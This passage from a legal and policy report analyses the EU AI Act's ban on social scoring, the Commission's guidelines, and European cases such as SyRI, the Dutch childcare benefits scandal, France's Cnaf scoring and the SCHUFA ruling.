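The score must rest on social behaviour, on personal or personality characteristics, or on both. The European Commission reads these terms broadly. Social behaviour includes attending cultural events, volunteering, paying debts, using services and obeying traffic rules. Personal characteristics include ethnicity, income, health, address, family situation, performance at work and type of car. "Personality characteristics" means much the same as "personal characteristics", though it can also refer to a profile that describes someone as a certain type of personality.

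The Commission's list of personal characteristics also includes "reliability". If an AI system infers from scattered records that someone is unreliable, that is an inferred characteristic, and a score based on it can fall under the ban even though no record describes the person that way. The Commission adds that inferences and predictions may be less accurate than known facts, and that authorities may take this into account when judging whether a scoring practice is fair.

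These categories seem to cover almost any information about a person. Library returns, rubbish collection, tax payments and volunteering are all social behaviour, so the municipality meets this condition.

### A score that leads to worse treatment

The score must be a cause of the treatment, but the ban can apply before anyone has been treated that way. Because the ban also applies to selling a system, the European Commission considers it enough that the system is capable of leading to such treatment or that someone intends it to.

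The score does not have to be the only cause of the outcome, so users cannot escape the ban simply by saying that the score did not determine it, as Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius feared they could. The ban also applies when people take part in the assessment, provided the AI output is important enough. For example, if a public authority combines an AI assessment of people's trustworthiness with a human assessment of further facts, the ban applies only if the AI score plays "a sufficiently important role in the final decision".

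The Commission does not say how important that is. The case is easy if an official almost always follows the score, but harder if the official uses it to choose which files to open and then decides each file on its merits. The Commission counts being singled out for an extra inspection as unfavourable treatment in itself. On that view, the score has already led to unfavourable treatment when the official opens the file, and a careful human decision afterwards does not undo it.

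Buying scores from someone else does not exempt an organisation from the prohibition. The Commission mentions a public authority that obtains a creditworthiness score from a specialised company, which calculates it using information about people's behaviour from various sources. The authority's treatment of a person can still result from that score.

The Commission considers that the ban may also cover rewards and preferential treatment, if the other conditions hold, because favouring some people means treating others less favourably in comparison. For example, a high score might move some people up the queue for housing or get them into an employment programme. The people who lose out do not have to belong to a group that discrimination law protects, such as an ethnic or religious minority.

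In the municipality, residents lose benefits and come under closer surveillance because of their scores. Losing benefits is detrimental treatment, and closer surveillance is at least unfavourable.

### Treatment in an unrelated context

The European Commission reads the first alternative as requiring that the data come from social contexts unrelated to the one in which the scoring takes place. The AI system must also use the data either with no apparent connection to the purpose of the evaluation or in a way that leads to generalised surveillance. The Commission expects that in most cases this also goes against people's reasonable expectations and breaks data protection law. FPF sees a clear link with the rule that organisations may not reuse personal data for incompatible purposes.

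The Commission's examples mix relevant and irrelevant data:

| Who scores, and why | Data the Commission accepts | Data it considers unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Tax authority, to choose tax returns for inspection | Income, property, cars, family members | Social habits, internet connections |
| Labour agency, to decide on support for unemployed people | Age, education | Marital status, chronic illness, addiction |
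| Welfare agency, to estimate benefit fraud | Lawfully collected data relevant to the benefit | Spouse's nationality or ethnic origin, social media behaviour, performance at work |

In the first two cases, the practice is illegal even though some of the data are relevant, so a scorer cannot make irrelevant data acceptable by adding relevant data.

The Commission's examples also imply that a context is fairly narrow, which has been disputed. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius had asked whether all financial records might count as one context. In one of the Commission's examples, an insurance company obtains information about customers' spending from a bank and uses AI to decide from it whether to refuse them life insurance or charge them more. The Commission calls the bank data unrelated, even though banking and insurance are both financial services.

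What makes data relevant is less clear. The examples imply that a statistical correlation with the purpose is not enough, since an internet connection might well help a model to predict fraud. If correlation were enough, any variable that improved a model's predictions would pass, and this half of the ban would prohibit only useless data. Authorities therefore need another standard, and the Commission refers them mainly to laws that specify which data an evaluator may use. Where no such law exists, scorers have to rely on whether a connection is "apparent", and people will disagree about that.

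Library and rubbish records have no apparent connection with a resident's right to benefits. Unpaid local taxes are more closely related, because the same municipality collects the taxes and pays the benefits, but a late payment does not show whether someone qualifies for help. The municipality example therefore seems to meet this alternative, although the Commission uses it only to illustrate the second.

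### Unjustified or disproportionate treatment

The second alternative applies even when all the data come from a related context. The European Commission compares the severity of the treatment's effect on a person, including on their fundamental rights, with the seriousness of their behaviour. Authorities should also consider the aim of the treatment, general principles of fairness and social justice, and any law that sets criteria and procedures for it. Treatment without a legitimate aim is unjustified even if it is mild.

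One example is a public agency that uses AI to look for children at risk. It profiles families on criteria such as unemployment and the parents' mental health, and adds information about the parents' behaviour from many contexts. It sometimes removes children after only a few missed doctor's appointments or traffic fines. According to Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, the Commission used a similar example in 2021, involving a missed appointment or a divorce, to illustrate a problem of context. It now treats the penalty as the problem. The case fits both alternatives, so a regulator who could not prove that the contexts were unrelated could still argue that taking a child away was disproportionate.

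Another case that the Commission places under both alternatives is based on the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. A tax authority profiles people who receive child benefits, using criteria such as low income and dual nationality, and sorts suspected fraudsters into categories such as "deliberate intent/gross negligence". Many lose the benefit, have to repay what they received and cannot use the normal arrangements for paying off debts. The labour agency example in the table is also based on a real system, which Poland used to profile unemployed people and abandoned after it was found unconstitutional. The practices the Commission can document are European, although lawmakers may have had China in mind.

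The municipality's withdrawal of benefits over an overdue book is clearly disproportionate. Any punishment for volunteering too little is unjustified, because that isn't misconduct.

Under the European Commission's Guidelines, providers and deployers bear the burden of proof when a market surveillance authority checks a system. They must show how it works, where its data came from, that the data are related to the context in which they use the score, and that any worse treatment is justified and proportionate. If courts accept this, a municipality's failure to explain its own scores would count against it, and the authority would not have to reconstruct them. But the Guidelines are not binding, and Article 5 itself does not mention a burden of proof.

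### China's defaulter list under the EU wording

The Commission designed the municipality example to fail every test. China's list of people who refuse to comply with court judgments is a real example and much harder to classify. The AI Act applies to providers that supply systems in the EU, deployers based there, and providers and deployers elsewhere if someone uses their system's output in the EU, so it does not govern what Chinese courts do within China. Suppose an EU country copied the list, including its bans on buying air and high-speed rail tickets and on joining the civil service.

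The copied list may involve no AI, which is the first obstacle to applying the EU ban. Judges decide whom to list, and railways and airlines check the resulting database of names. A database that only returns the names officials have entered is not an AI system, so the ban would probably not apply, however harsh the list's effects. This would change if the courts used AI to predict which debtors were hiding money and listed those with the highest scores.

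If they did, several conditions would be easy to meet. A label such as "defaulter" can be a score, and the Commission gives the payment of debts as an example of social behaviour. It would not matter that the railway refusing a ticket relies on a listing by another organisation, the court.

It is less certain that a listing meets the time condition. A debtor may refuse to pay for years, but the listing can rest on a single court file. The Commission excludes one-off ratings that use data from one very specific context, and a defendant could argue that a listing is such a rating. This argument would be weaker for an AI system that also examined the debtor's bank records, travel and family transfers over several years.

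Whether the contexts are unrelated depends on the penalty. The ban on expensive travel is connected to an unpaid judgment because it stops debtors from spending money on comfort while they claim to be unable to pay a creditor. The connection is weaker for the bar on civil service jobs, because a salary would help the debtor to pay. There was no connection when Chinese schools refused to admit defaulters' children, who owed nothing themselves.

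The government's best defence would be that the list is lawful enforcement. Making people obey court judgments is a legitimate aim, and the AI Act's preamble exempts lawful evaluations for a specific purpose. But a national law would not be a complete defence, because the European Commission expects such laws to comply with EU law and any worse treatment they impose to be justified and proportionate. A short travel ban on a debtor who has hidden assets might meet that standard, but publishing the name of someone who cannot pay would be much harder to defend. Even Chinese judges no longer list debtors who have no assets.

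The ban may cover some other parts of Chinese social credit but not others. Joint punishment comes closest in spirit to what is banned because it best fits the idea of treatment in unrelated contexts. But it too can work without AI, so it may be legal under the ban, while an AI-driven fraud model in a European welfare office is not. City scores that bring only perks might be prohibited, given the Commission's view of rewards, if AI calculated them and the perks were unrelated to the behaviour scored. Company grades mostly fall outside the ban because it protects people rather than companies.

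The Commission illustrates the ban with the example of a government that rates citizens on their social lives, online activity, purchases and record of paying bills on time, and makes it harder for those with low scores to travel, borrow, rent or find work. The ban would fully cover the single score that many people wrongly believe China uses, but not most of what China actually does.

A European equivalent of the defaulter list might come from companies instead. In the 2026 review, some respondents asked for AI systems used in debt collection and enforcement to count as high-risk, because energy, telecom and financial providers increasingly use them. The European Commission did not propose a change, but it will monitor how widely companies use these systems and whether they harm vulnerable consumers.

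## What kinds of scoring does the EU ban leave legal?

Most scoring of people in Europe remains legal. Recital 31, part of the AI Act's preamble, states that the ban "should not affect lawful evaluation practices" that serve a specific purpose and comply with EU and national law. Courts use a preamble to interpret a law, but a preamble cannot add an exception that the article does not contain. Recital 31 is therefore best read as guidance on when the ban applies. The ban does not apply to a bank that scores borrowers for a defined purpose, with relevant data and proportionate consequences.

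Almost all of the European Commission's examples of legal scoring come with a condition that the data must be relevant or that any worse treatment must be justified and proportionate. These conditions restate those in the ban itself. No industry has a general exemption, and a scorer acting legally today could break the law by changing its data or how it uses the result.

### When legal scoring becomes illegal

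For credit scoring, the relevant data are a customer's income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. In the Commission's view, the ban covers a credit agency that decides on a housing loan using unrelated personal characteristics. FPF points out that the EU's Consumer Credit Directive already forbids lenders to take data from social networks, or to use especially sensitive data such as health records, when they assess a borrower.

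Companies may use transactions, data about how customers use the service, customers' history and other objectively relevant sources to check for fraud, as long as the consequences are proportionate to the fraud. The Commission objects to a fraud check on student housing grants that relies on students' internet connections, family status or level of education.

Some car insurers set premiums using telematics devices, which record how a customer drives. If the device shows speeding, the insurer can raise the premium in proportion to the extra risk of an accident. A tenfold increase after one lapse would probably be disproportionate. If the insurer passed the record to an employer who used it to reject applicants for desk jobs, the data would come from an unrelated context.

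Online platforms may profile users for safety if they use relevant data and keep penalties proportionate to the misbehaviour. Permanently excluding someone for one rude comment might be disproportionate. A shopping platform may offer faster returns, or refunds that don't require sending the goods back, to customers who buy a lot and return little. The Commission accepts this partly because other customers can still use the standard returns process. The practice would be much harder to defend if the platform denied low scorers that process or sold the scores to landlords.

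The police have the widest permission. They may use AI to score people on their social behaviour in many contexts, which would be a warning sign of illegal scoring almost anywhere else. The data must be relevant to preventing, detecting or prosecuting crimes, and any worse treatment must be justified and proportionate. The same score would probably be illegal if a housing office used it to rank applicants. The Act separately bans the police from using only a profile or personality traits to predict that someone will commit a crime.

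### What falls outside the ban

The largest gap is national security. The AI Act does not apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This exemption applies whatever kind of organisation is involved, so it also covers a private contractor working for an intelligence service. An intelligence service could score every resident's loyalty from shopping, travel and library records without breaking the EU ban, though constitutional and human rights law might stop it.

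The Court of Justice limits this gap somewhat by defining national security as protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society, for instance against terrorism. Road safety and the administration of justice do not qualify. A company that sells one system for both intelligence work and policing has to comply with the Act, and so does a police force that takes over a system from an intelligence service. The Act also binds the EU's police agency, Europol, and its border agency, Frontex. A smaller exemption covers foreign authorities that use AI under agreements on police and judicial cooperation with the EU, if those agreements protect fundamental rights adequately.

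People who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes have no duties as deployers. Parents who ask an AI system to rate a babysitter's trustworthiness would probably be exempt. But the Commission treats any activity that regularly brings someone an economic benefit as professional, so a private landlord who screens tenants would seem not to be exempt. The company that supplies the system has to comply in either case.

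The Act does not apply to systems that serve only scientific research. Developers may also build and test a scoring system before releasing it, but this exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions. A municipality could train a model on old library records, but it could not test the model by cutting residents' benefits.

Releasing a system as open source does not exempt it from the ban. The Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk, fall under one of the Article 5 bans or are subject to certain transparency duties. An open licence lets other people use and modify a program, but it doesn't protect the people the program scores. A hobbyist who posts scoring code outside any commercial activity may not be "placing it on the market" as the Act defines the term. A city that downloaded the code and scored its residents in a prohibited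 way would still break the law.

The ban does not protect companies, but it can cover a score given to an organisation if that score combines evaluations of individuals and directly affects those individuals. For example, the ban could apply if an AI system rated a school by scoring its students' behaviour and the students were worse off as a result.

The ban also doesn't cover user ratings, such as the stars that passengers give a driver. The Commission regards them as a mere sum of human opinions, which doesn't necessarily involve AI. They can fall under the ban if a platform combines them with other information and has an AI system evaluate the driver. In the Commission's late-2024 consultation, some respondents named Uber's use of passenger ratings as an example of banned scoring, because low ratings can cost drivers their livelihood. Under the Commission's reading, whether the ban applies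 would depend on whether AI analyses the ratings and whether the penalty is related and proportionate to the driver's conduct.

### Software that may not count as AI

The ban covers only AI systems, and recital 12 of the Act excludes software based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". From 2012 to 2023 the Dutch student finance agency, DUO, chose students for home visits using a risk profile based on criteria such as type of education and distance from the parents' home. Amnesty International Nederland (2025), in a submission with two other rights groups, called the profile discriminatory but noted that it is unclear whether the AI Act covers rule-based profiles like this one. DUO's checks closely resemble the Commission's example of illegal scoring for student housing grants, except that the authority in the example uses AI.

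Financial firms also want the definition of AI to exclude statistical models. In a joint statement, *Understanding Credit Scoring* (January 2023), the European Banking Federation joined credit bureaus and other lenders in urging lawmakers to protect existing credit scoring. In its reply to the Commission's consultation, the Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME, 2024) argued that linear regression, logistic regression and decision trees are not AI, because people design them and their structure stays fixed after training. Logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome such as default, is a standard method of credit scoring. If AFME is right, much credit scoring would escape both the ban and the duties for high-risk systems.

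In its consultation questions, the Commission treated inference, including the ability to derive a model from data before release, as the key feature of an AI system. It did not consider adaptiveness decisive. This suggests that a regression model can count as an AI system because its weights come from data on past borrowers, while a rule-based profile may not because officials write its rules. That is a good reason to treat the two differently, but doing so would let an authority escape the ban by switching from a model to hand-written rules.

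Amnesty International Nederland stresses that discriminatory systems are illegal whether or not they count as AI, and worries that attention to the AI Act could distract supervisors from simpler systems. Data protection and consumer law still apply too. The Commission notes that social scoring by traders may be an unfair commercial practice even where the EU ban does not cover it.

### Tensions in the Guidelines

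The Commission says the social scoring ban has "a broad scope of application", but it also wants authorities to interpret all the Article 5 bans narrowly. The two statements are compatible if the first is about who must comply (public and private bodies in every sector) and the second is about what they must not do. But the Commission also reads several of the ban's conditions broadly. For example, it counts rewards as potentially unfavourable treatment of people who don't receive them.

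It argues for a narrow reading because the prohibited practices interfere most with other people's freedoms and carry the highest fines. The fines are a good reason, since people should be able to tell in advance what the law will punish. But the interference with freedom seems to be a reason to read the bans broadly.

The Commission's examples about migrants and refugee camps are harder to reconcile. It suggests that the ban may apply to surveillance to spot migrants likely to abscond. It then lists as legal using data from refugee camps, such as how well people comply with rules, to decide on resettlement or employment. The two examples don't directly contradict each other, because the first illustrates only the time condition. But the Commission also includes resettlement and employment programmes among the cases where preferring some people may amount to illegal treatment of others.

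It explains the legal case by saying that behaviour in the camp is "relevant for the purpose of assessment", provided the authority follows migration law. It does not explain why obeying camp rules is relevant to whether someone should get a job. It is stricter about relevance elsewhere, for instance in rejecting the use of work performance to detect benefit fraud. A migration authority could use the resettlement example to defend much of the surveillance that the absconding example calls into question.

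The Commission expects the duties for high-risk systems to help keep lawful scoring from becoming illegal. These duties were due to apply to credit scoring and public benefits from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027. By then, the ban will have applied for almost three years. Until the duties apply, the AI Act does not require scorers to keep the records and run the checks that would show whether they are obeying the ban.

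Some legal scoring will fall outside the duties for high-risk systems even after those duties take effect. The Commission mentions risk assessment in life and health insurance as high-risk, but not car insurance or shop loyalty scores.

The duties may also achieve less than the Commission hopes. Before the ban took effect, the Dutch data protection authority asked organisations how they understood it. According to PPC Land's report on the authority's summary of the replies, respondents cited research showing that transparency does not guarantee fairer outcomes from social scoring. Transparency can make people trust the procedure more, but they still tend to rely too heavily on the score. Those who are scored may then find it hard to recover from a low score. Besides transparency, respondents wanted independent audits and ways to challenge results.

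### Is the ban too weak or too vague?

Civil society groups argue that the exceptions could protect scoring that has harmed people in Europe. 21 organisations asked the Commission in January 2025 to make clear that the ban covers existing scoring in welfare and migration procedures, according to Agence Europe's *NGOs call on European Commission to prioritise fundamental rights*. Statewatch's *Human rights must be central guiding basis for new AI guidelines* quotes their complaint of "various grave loopholes" in the Act, especially in policing and migration. CAIDP Europe, a digital policy group, told the Dutch authority that the ban should be unambiguous and have no loopholes.

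Their case is strong because almost any scorer can name a specific purpose. A welfare office looking for fraud has one, and it can usually claim that its data are relevant. Governments can also expand the data that agencies may lawfully use by letting them share it. In the Netherlands, about 170 municipalities and several national bodies, including the tax and immigration services, combine data for joint fraud checks under a statute. If authorities accept that lawfully shared data are related to each other, a government could avoid half of the ban by passing data-sharing laws. Amnesty International Nederland argues that data shared in this way lose their connection with the context in which an agency collected them. ARTICLE 19's *Human rights must be at the heart of the upcoming Commission guidelines* also calls for limits on what counts as related data, and asks the Commission to cover proxies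 such as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity or income.

The Dutch groups go further and want all automated risk profiling to count as social scoring. They reason that estimating how likely someone is to break a rule, without any concrete suspicion, amounts to judging how reliable that person is. This is a convincing account of what a social score is, but it doesn't show that every such score is illegal, because the ban applies only if the scoring also involves unrelated data or unjustified or disproportionate treatment. A tax authority that compares people's income with their property to choose returns for inspection may meet neither condition.

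Lenders and insurers have the opposite worry, that the ban covers too much. Financial rules require banks to assess borrowers and look for financial crime, so they cannot avoid the risk by giving up scoring. AFME asked the Commission to exclude these mandatory activities from the Article 5 bans because other laws already control them. The Commission's examples don't make clear whether lenders may use borderline data, such as rent arrears, gambling or frequent job changes. Because violations carry the Act's highest fines, a cautious bank may ignore information that would have helped someone without a credit history get a loan. In its comments on the Digital Fairness Act, a planned consumer law, Insurance Europe makes a related case for scoring that rewards safe behaviour.

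The 2024 consultation gives some support to the complaint about vagueness. CEPS's *Analysis of EU AI Office stakeholder consultations* (2025), a study that the Brussels think tank wrote for the Commission, records how many of the 383 respondents wanted each part of the ban clarified:

| Part of the ban | Respondents who wanted clarification |
|---|---|
| Evaluating people by behaviour or characteristics | 168 |
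| Unrelated contexts | 146 |
| Detrimental or unfavourable treatment | 142 |
| Unjustified or disproportionate treatment | 134 |
| Supplying or using an AI system | 42 |
| None of these | 46 |

Only 85 respondents knew of a specific AI system whose status was unclear to them, while 74 knew of one that they thought met every condition of the ban. Industry groups, providers and deployers made up 47.2% of respondents and ordinary citizens 5.7%, so the figures mostly reflect the views of organisations. The consultation also came before the Commission's Guidelines, which list credit scoring and fraud prevention as legitimate. AFME left the social scoring questions blank and made its request under other bans, which suggests that social scoring was not its main concern.

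The Commission says authorities must assess each case on its facts, and it treats its own examples as indicative. The best argument for this is that the same information can be appropriate in one context and abusive in another. The Commission accepts an AI system that gathers data on schizophrenia from various sources to diagnose patients, but objects when a labour agency uses data on chronic illness to decide who gets help finding work. Banning health data outright would block the diagnosis as well as the agency's scoring, and if the law instead listed banned products, providers could get around it by renaming them.

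Genicot defends the flexible wording for a similar reason. The article argues that the ban makes a difference in Europe even though the Act allows the common kinds of scoring as high-risk systems. The boundary between banned and high-risk scoring is far from clear-cut, in Genicot's view, so people can use the ban against disproportionate uses of scores that are otherwise legal. The Commission agrees with this reading, but its team saw a draft of Genicot's article and reproduced some statements from it in the Guidelines, so its agreement is not independent support.

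A flexible rule can address both complaints, but only as authorities and courts decide cases. Until then, banks have to guess which scoring is legal, and so do people with low scores who may have a claim.

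## How have European courts and regulators treated scoring under other laws?

European courts and regulators have stopped or limited several scoring systems without using the AI Act. They relied mostly on the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights and on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, which has applied since 2018.

Two GDPR rules matter most for scoring. Under purpose limitation, organisations must collect personal data for specified purposes and may not reuse it in ways incompatible with those purposes. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented.

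### SyRI

SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) was a Dutch government system for finding people who might be committing benefit, tax or labour fraud. The most detailed public description of it is in The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the judgment that ended its use.

Municipalities, the tax administration, the immigration service and other agencies could ask the social affairs minister to link their files. The law allowed 17 categories of data, including work, fines, taxes, property, housing, debts, pensions, benefits and immigrants' integration duties. A government foundation replaced names with codes and checked the files against a risk model. The model gave points for each indicator, with more for rarer ones. One indicator the government mentioned was having several lock-up garages in a neighbourhood and registering several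 vehicles within a short time. Anyone who scored above a threshold became a potential hit. The foundation then restored the names, and analysts at the labour inspectorate chose whom to report as worth investigating.

A risk report could stay on a register for two years. Nobody had to tell the person it concerned, though the police and prosecutors could request it.

A coalition of civil society groups sued, and the court agreed with the government on several points. It accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the sums were large. The government put welfare fraud alone at between half a billion and one billion euros. The claimants argued that SyRI projects had produced no results, but the court did not require the government to prove in advance that the system worked. The court also held that using risk profiles does not in itself violate the right to private life.

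The government lost mainly because of secrecy. It would not disclose the indicators, the risk model or the data used in particular projects, because it said people might adjust their behaviour. It described the model as a simple decision tree, but the court could not check this. People named in a risk report could hardly defend themselves against it. The court also could not tell whether the model disadvantaged poor people or immigrants. The judges saw a real risk of such bias because SyRI could apply risk profiles to large amounts of data. The government had used SyRI only in "problem districts", which the judges did not consider unlawful in itself.

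The court also objected to the amount of data, finding it "hard to imagine any type of personal data that is not eligible" for use in SyRI. Each agency judged for itself whether its files were necessary, and no independent body reviewed the combined files beforehand.

The court declared that the SyRI provisions had no binding effect, and the government did not appeal. But the judges left in force the separate section of the law that lets the agencies share data. They also did not decide whether SyRI broke Article 22, although they found that a risk report significantly affects a person's private life even if no investigation follows. A government that published its indicators and had an independent body review each project could therefore argue that it had met the court's main objections.

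### The benefits scandal and the fraud list

For years the Dutch tax administration treated missing documents and small errors by parents who received childcare benefits as grounds for reclaiming the whole benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. This drove tens of thousands of families into financial trouble, and the Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021. The administration used a self-learning model to help choose which applications to check, and one of the model's risk indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

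The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax administration 2.75 million euros in December 2021. It found that the administration had kept records of applicants' dual nationality that it no longer needed, and had used nationality to assess risk and to look for organised fraud.

A second fine, of 3.7 million euros, followed in April 2022 over the Fraude Signaleringsvoorziening (FSV), a list on which the tax administration had recorded suspicions regarding about 270,000 people. The information came from its own systems, other authorities and third parties. FPF reports that the regulator found the administration had no legal basis for processing these data and had not defined its purpose well enough. The Netherlands' highest administrative court later ruled that people on the list can ask a court to review the finance ministry's refusal to compensate them.

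The regulator did not have to show that anyone was treated disproportionately or that the list involved AI. But the fines came years too late for the families, and one public body paid them to another with public money.

### France's suspicion scores

Cnaf, the family branch of the French welfare system, scores people on a much larger scale than SyRI did. La Quadrature du Net, the French digital rights group leading the case against it, says in its statement *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) that the system analyses data on more than 32 million people every month and produces more than 13 million scores. A person's score rises if they have a low income, are unemployed, or receive the minimum income benefit or disability benefits.

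According to Cnaf (2026), the algorithm is a decision aid that directs inspectors to the riskiest files. Local offices also check files in which their software, their staff or an outside partner has detected an anomaly. The agency also uses its data to help people, for instance by finding those who may be missing out on an in-work benefit.

Fifteen organisations took the agency to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, in October 2024, and ten more joined in January 2026. They argue that the scoring breaks data protection law and discriminates. France's rights ombudsperson supported the discrimination claim in an opinion to the court in October 2025. The claimants have also submitted an internal Cnaf study that they say acknowledges discriminatory effects.

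In January 2026 Cnaf introduced a new model and published its source code, which it had previously refused to do for a model in use. Publishing the code addresses part of the objection that defeated SyRI, but not the discrimination claim. In a court filing that February, La Quadrature du Net (2026) pointed out that the internal study had examined the new model as well as the old one.

In November 2025 an ethics working group advising the agency discussed why some groups are over-represented among high scores. According to the minutes (Cnaf, 2025), the Council of Europe has urged agencies since 2017 to abandon such scoring models. That would mean choosing files at random, or at least rigorously justifying any other method.

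Over-representation does not prove illegal discrimination. People on low incomes often receive benefits that depend on frequent, complicated declarations, so their files may contain more mistakes. The claimants want the EU's Court of Justice to decide, for the whole EU, whether this justifies checking these recipients more often. They expected a hearing in spring 2026, but no ruling appears to have followed by early December.

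Cnaf reports that it carried out 29.2 million checks in 2025 and detected 508.8 million euros of fraud, up from 449.2 million the year before. These totals do not show that the scoring works, because nearly all the checks are automatic comparisons of records, which need no suspicion score. A useful test would compare the errors found in high-scoring files with those found in files chosen at random.

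France Travail, the public employment service, has also been testing an algorithm that sorts jobseekers' files by 26 criteria and was trained on 60,000 earlier checks, according to Jonniaux (2026), in *France Travail utilise un algorithme IA pour repérer et contrôler les chômeurs*. La Quadrature du Net's *France Travail expérimente une IA générative de contrôle* (2026) describes a leaked presentation in which managers plan a generative AI tool that would read a jobseeker's whole file, summarise it and list points for attention. At first, the tool would not be able to start checks or contact anyone. The managers expect the time saved to help them reach 1.5 million checks in 2027, 400,000 more than in 2026, without hiring more staff. They want checks to be systematic by 2030.

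La Quadrature du Net predicts that the tool will eventually both choose whom to check and question people itself. This prediction goes beyond the first stage the managers describe, but the aim of "continuous" checks makes it plausible.

French agencies can also share information across contexts without any algorithm. Police officers trigger several thousand benefit checks a year by reporting suspicions to the welfare offices, according to La Quadrature du Net (2026), which began a legal challenge in November. Benefit inspectors sometimes ask the police for information from police files. A former inspector described noting the number plates of cars outside the home of a claimant who reported living alone, then asking the police who owned them, to find out whether the claimant had a partner. La Quadrature du Net argues that the agreements governing these exchanges set no real limits and break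 the GDPR.

### Denmark and Sweden

Amnesty International's *Coded Injustice* (2024) describes up to 60 models that Denmark's benefits authority, Udbetaling Danmark, uses to flag people for fraud checks. One model looks for pensioners and parents who claim to be single but may have a partner, partly by treating some living arrangements as unusual. Another looks for strong ties to countries outside the European Economic Area. The models draw on data such as residence, citizenship, place of birth and family relationships.

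Amnesty thinks the system probably amounts to banned social scoring, which the authority disputes. The authority gave Amnesty redacted documents but refused full access to the system's code and data. Amnesty's report can therefore show that the inputs are troubling, but not how often the models flag the wrong people or which groups account for most of the errors.

In a 2024 investigation, the non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet examined the model that Sweden's social insurance agency, Försäkringskassan, used to select parents for checks when they claimed benefits for staying home with a sick child. Using records of people the agency had investigated in 2017, they found that the model was more likely to wrongly select women, people with foreign backgrounds, low earners and people without a degree.

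Sweden's data protection authority then opened an inquiry. The agency stopped using the system during the inquiry, and the authority closed the case in November 2025 because the risk had ended. It never ruled on whether the system had been legal, so the outcome gives other agencies little guidance.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems from the start. Guo, Geiger and Braun describe the project in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025). The city's model, Smart Check, assessed welfare applications using 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and earlier benefits. The developers left out nationality, gender and age, chose a type of model whose results staff could explain, consulted outside experts and tested for bias.

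The first version, trained on about 3,400 past investigations, wrongly flagged people with a migration background more often than others. The developers gave the training cases different weights, which largely removed the gap. In 2023 the city ran a three-month pilot on nearly 1,600 applications. This time the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also flagged more people than caseworkers did and was no better at finding applications that needed investigation. The city ended the project that November.

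Amsterdam tested whether its model improved on the caseworkers, and dropped the model when it did not. No court or regulator in the other cases had such direct evidence on that question. But one pilot does not prove that a fair model is impossible, and with so few applications the measured bias could change from one sample to the next.

### Credit scores and Article 22

In December 2023, the Court of Justice rejected credit bureaus' long-standing defence against Article 22, that they only calculated scores and the banks made the decisions. The case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau. SCHUFA had told an applicant who was refused a loan what their score was and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the weight of each factor secret.

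The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract, as FPF summarises the ruling. Otherwise there would have been a gap in protection, since the bureau would have owed no explanation for a decision it didn't make, and the bank could not have given one without knowing how the score was calculated.

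Under the ruling, a lender can still argue that it looks at the score but does not draw strongly on it. De Cooman, in a legal analysis of the judgment, identifies several older disputes about Article 22, including whether it prohibits automated decisions or only lets people object to them, and which step counts as the decision when profiling has several stages. The second dispute also matters for welfare. An AI tool's conclusion might count as the decision if France Travail's staff merely approve it, but probably would not if they examine the file themselves.

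In February 2025 the court ruled on what explanation people are entitled to when an automated decision affects them. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer was entitled to learn which personal data the check used and how. A complicated formula is not enough, but an explanation of how different data would have changed the result may be. American borrowers could not get such an explanation when they wondered whether using less of their credit limit would raise their score.

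A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much of it the person being scored may see. SyRI's operators had kept their model secret from everyone, including the judges.

From 20 November 2026, a much simpler rule in the Consumer Credit Directive also bars lenders from using social network data. The consumer does not have to show that the data were inaccurate or the contexts unrelated. Consumers can also ask for a person to review a loan application that is processed automatically. The directive covers only consumer credit, so it does not stop a landlord from reading an applicant's posts.

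### What would the GDPR proposal change?

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR, in a bill separate from the Digital Omnibus that changed the AI Act. Article 22 currently gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions, with three exceptions. The new version would instead allow organisations to make such decisions only in those three cases. Any other fully automated decision would be illegal whether or not anyone objected, which would settle one of the disputes De Cooman describes.

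The more important change is that an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. Today a borrower can argue that a bank does not need to automate refusals because it has loan officers. Under the proposal that argument would fail, though the borrower could still ask for human review and contest the result.

The proposal would not reverse the SCHUFA ruling, because it does not redefine "decision". It would also make little difference to welfare agencies, which usually rely on a law rather than a contract.

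### What a claimant has to show

| Rule | What the claimant must show | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Right to private life | The state's scoring interferes with private life; the state must then justify it | Mostly binds public bodies |
| Purpose limitation | An organisation reused personal data for an incompatible purpose | Consent or a suitable law can permit the reuse |
| Article 22 | An automated decision, or a score others rely on heavily, had a significant effect | Exceptions for contracts, laws and consent |
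| Discrimination law | Facts suggesting that a protected group is worse off | The scorer may be able to justify the difference |
| Consumer credit rule | The lender used social network data | Covers only consumer credit |
| EU ban | An AI system scored people, and this leads or could lead to unrelated, unjustified or disproportionate treatment | Does not cover software too simple to count as AI |

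Claimants will often find the older laws easier to use. The FSV was unlawful because it had no legal basis, regardless of how the people on it were treated. The EU ban covers only AI systems, so it might not have applied to SyRI if that really was a simple decision tree written by officials, and it would not apply to a police officer phoning a benefit inspector. The GDPR can also help people use the ban, since an explanation under the Dun & Bradstreet ruling may reveal that a score used data from an unrelated context.

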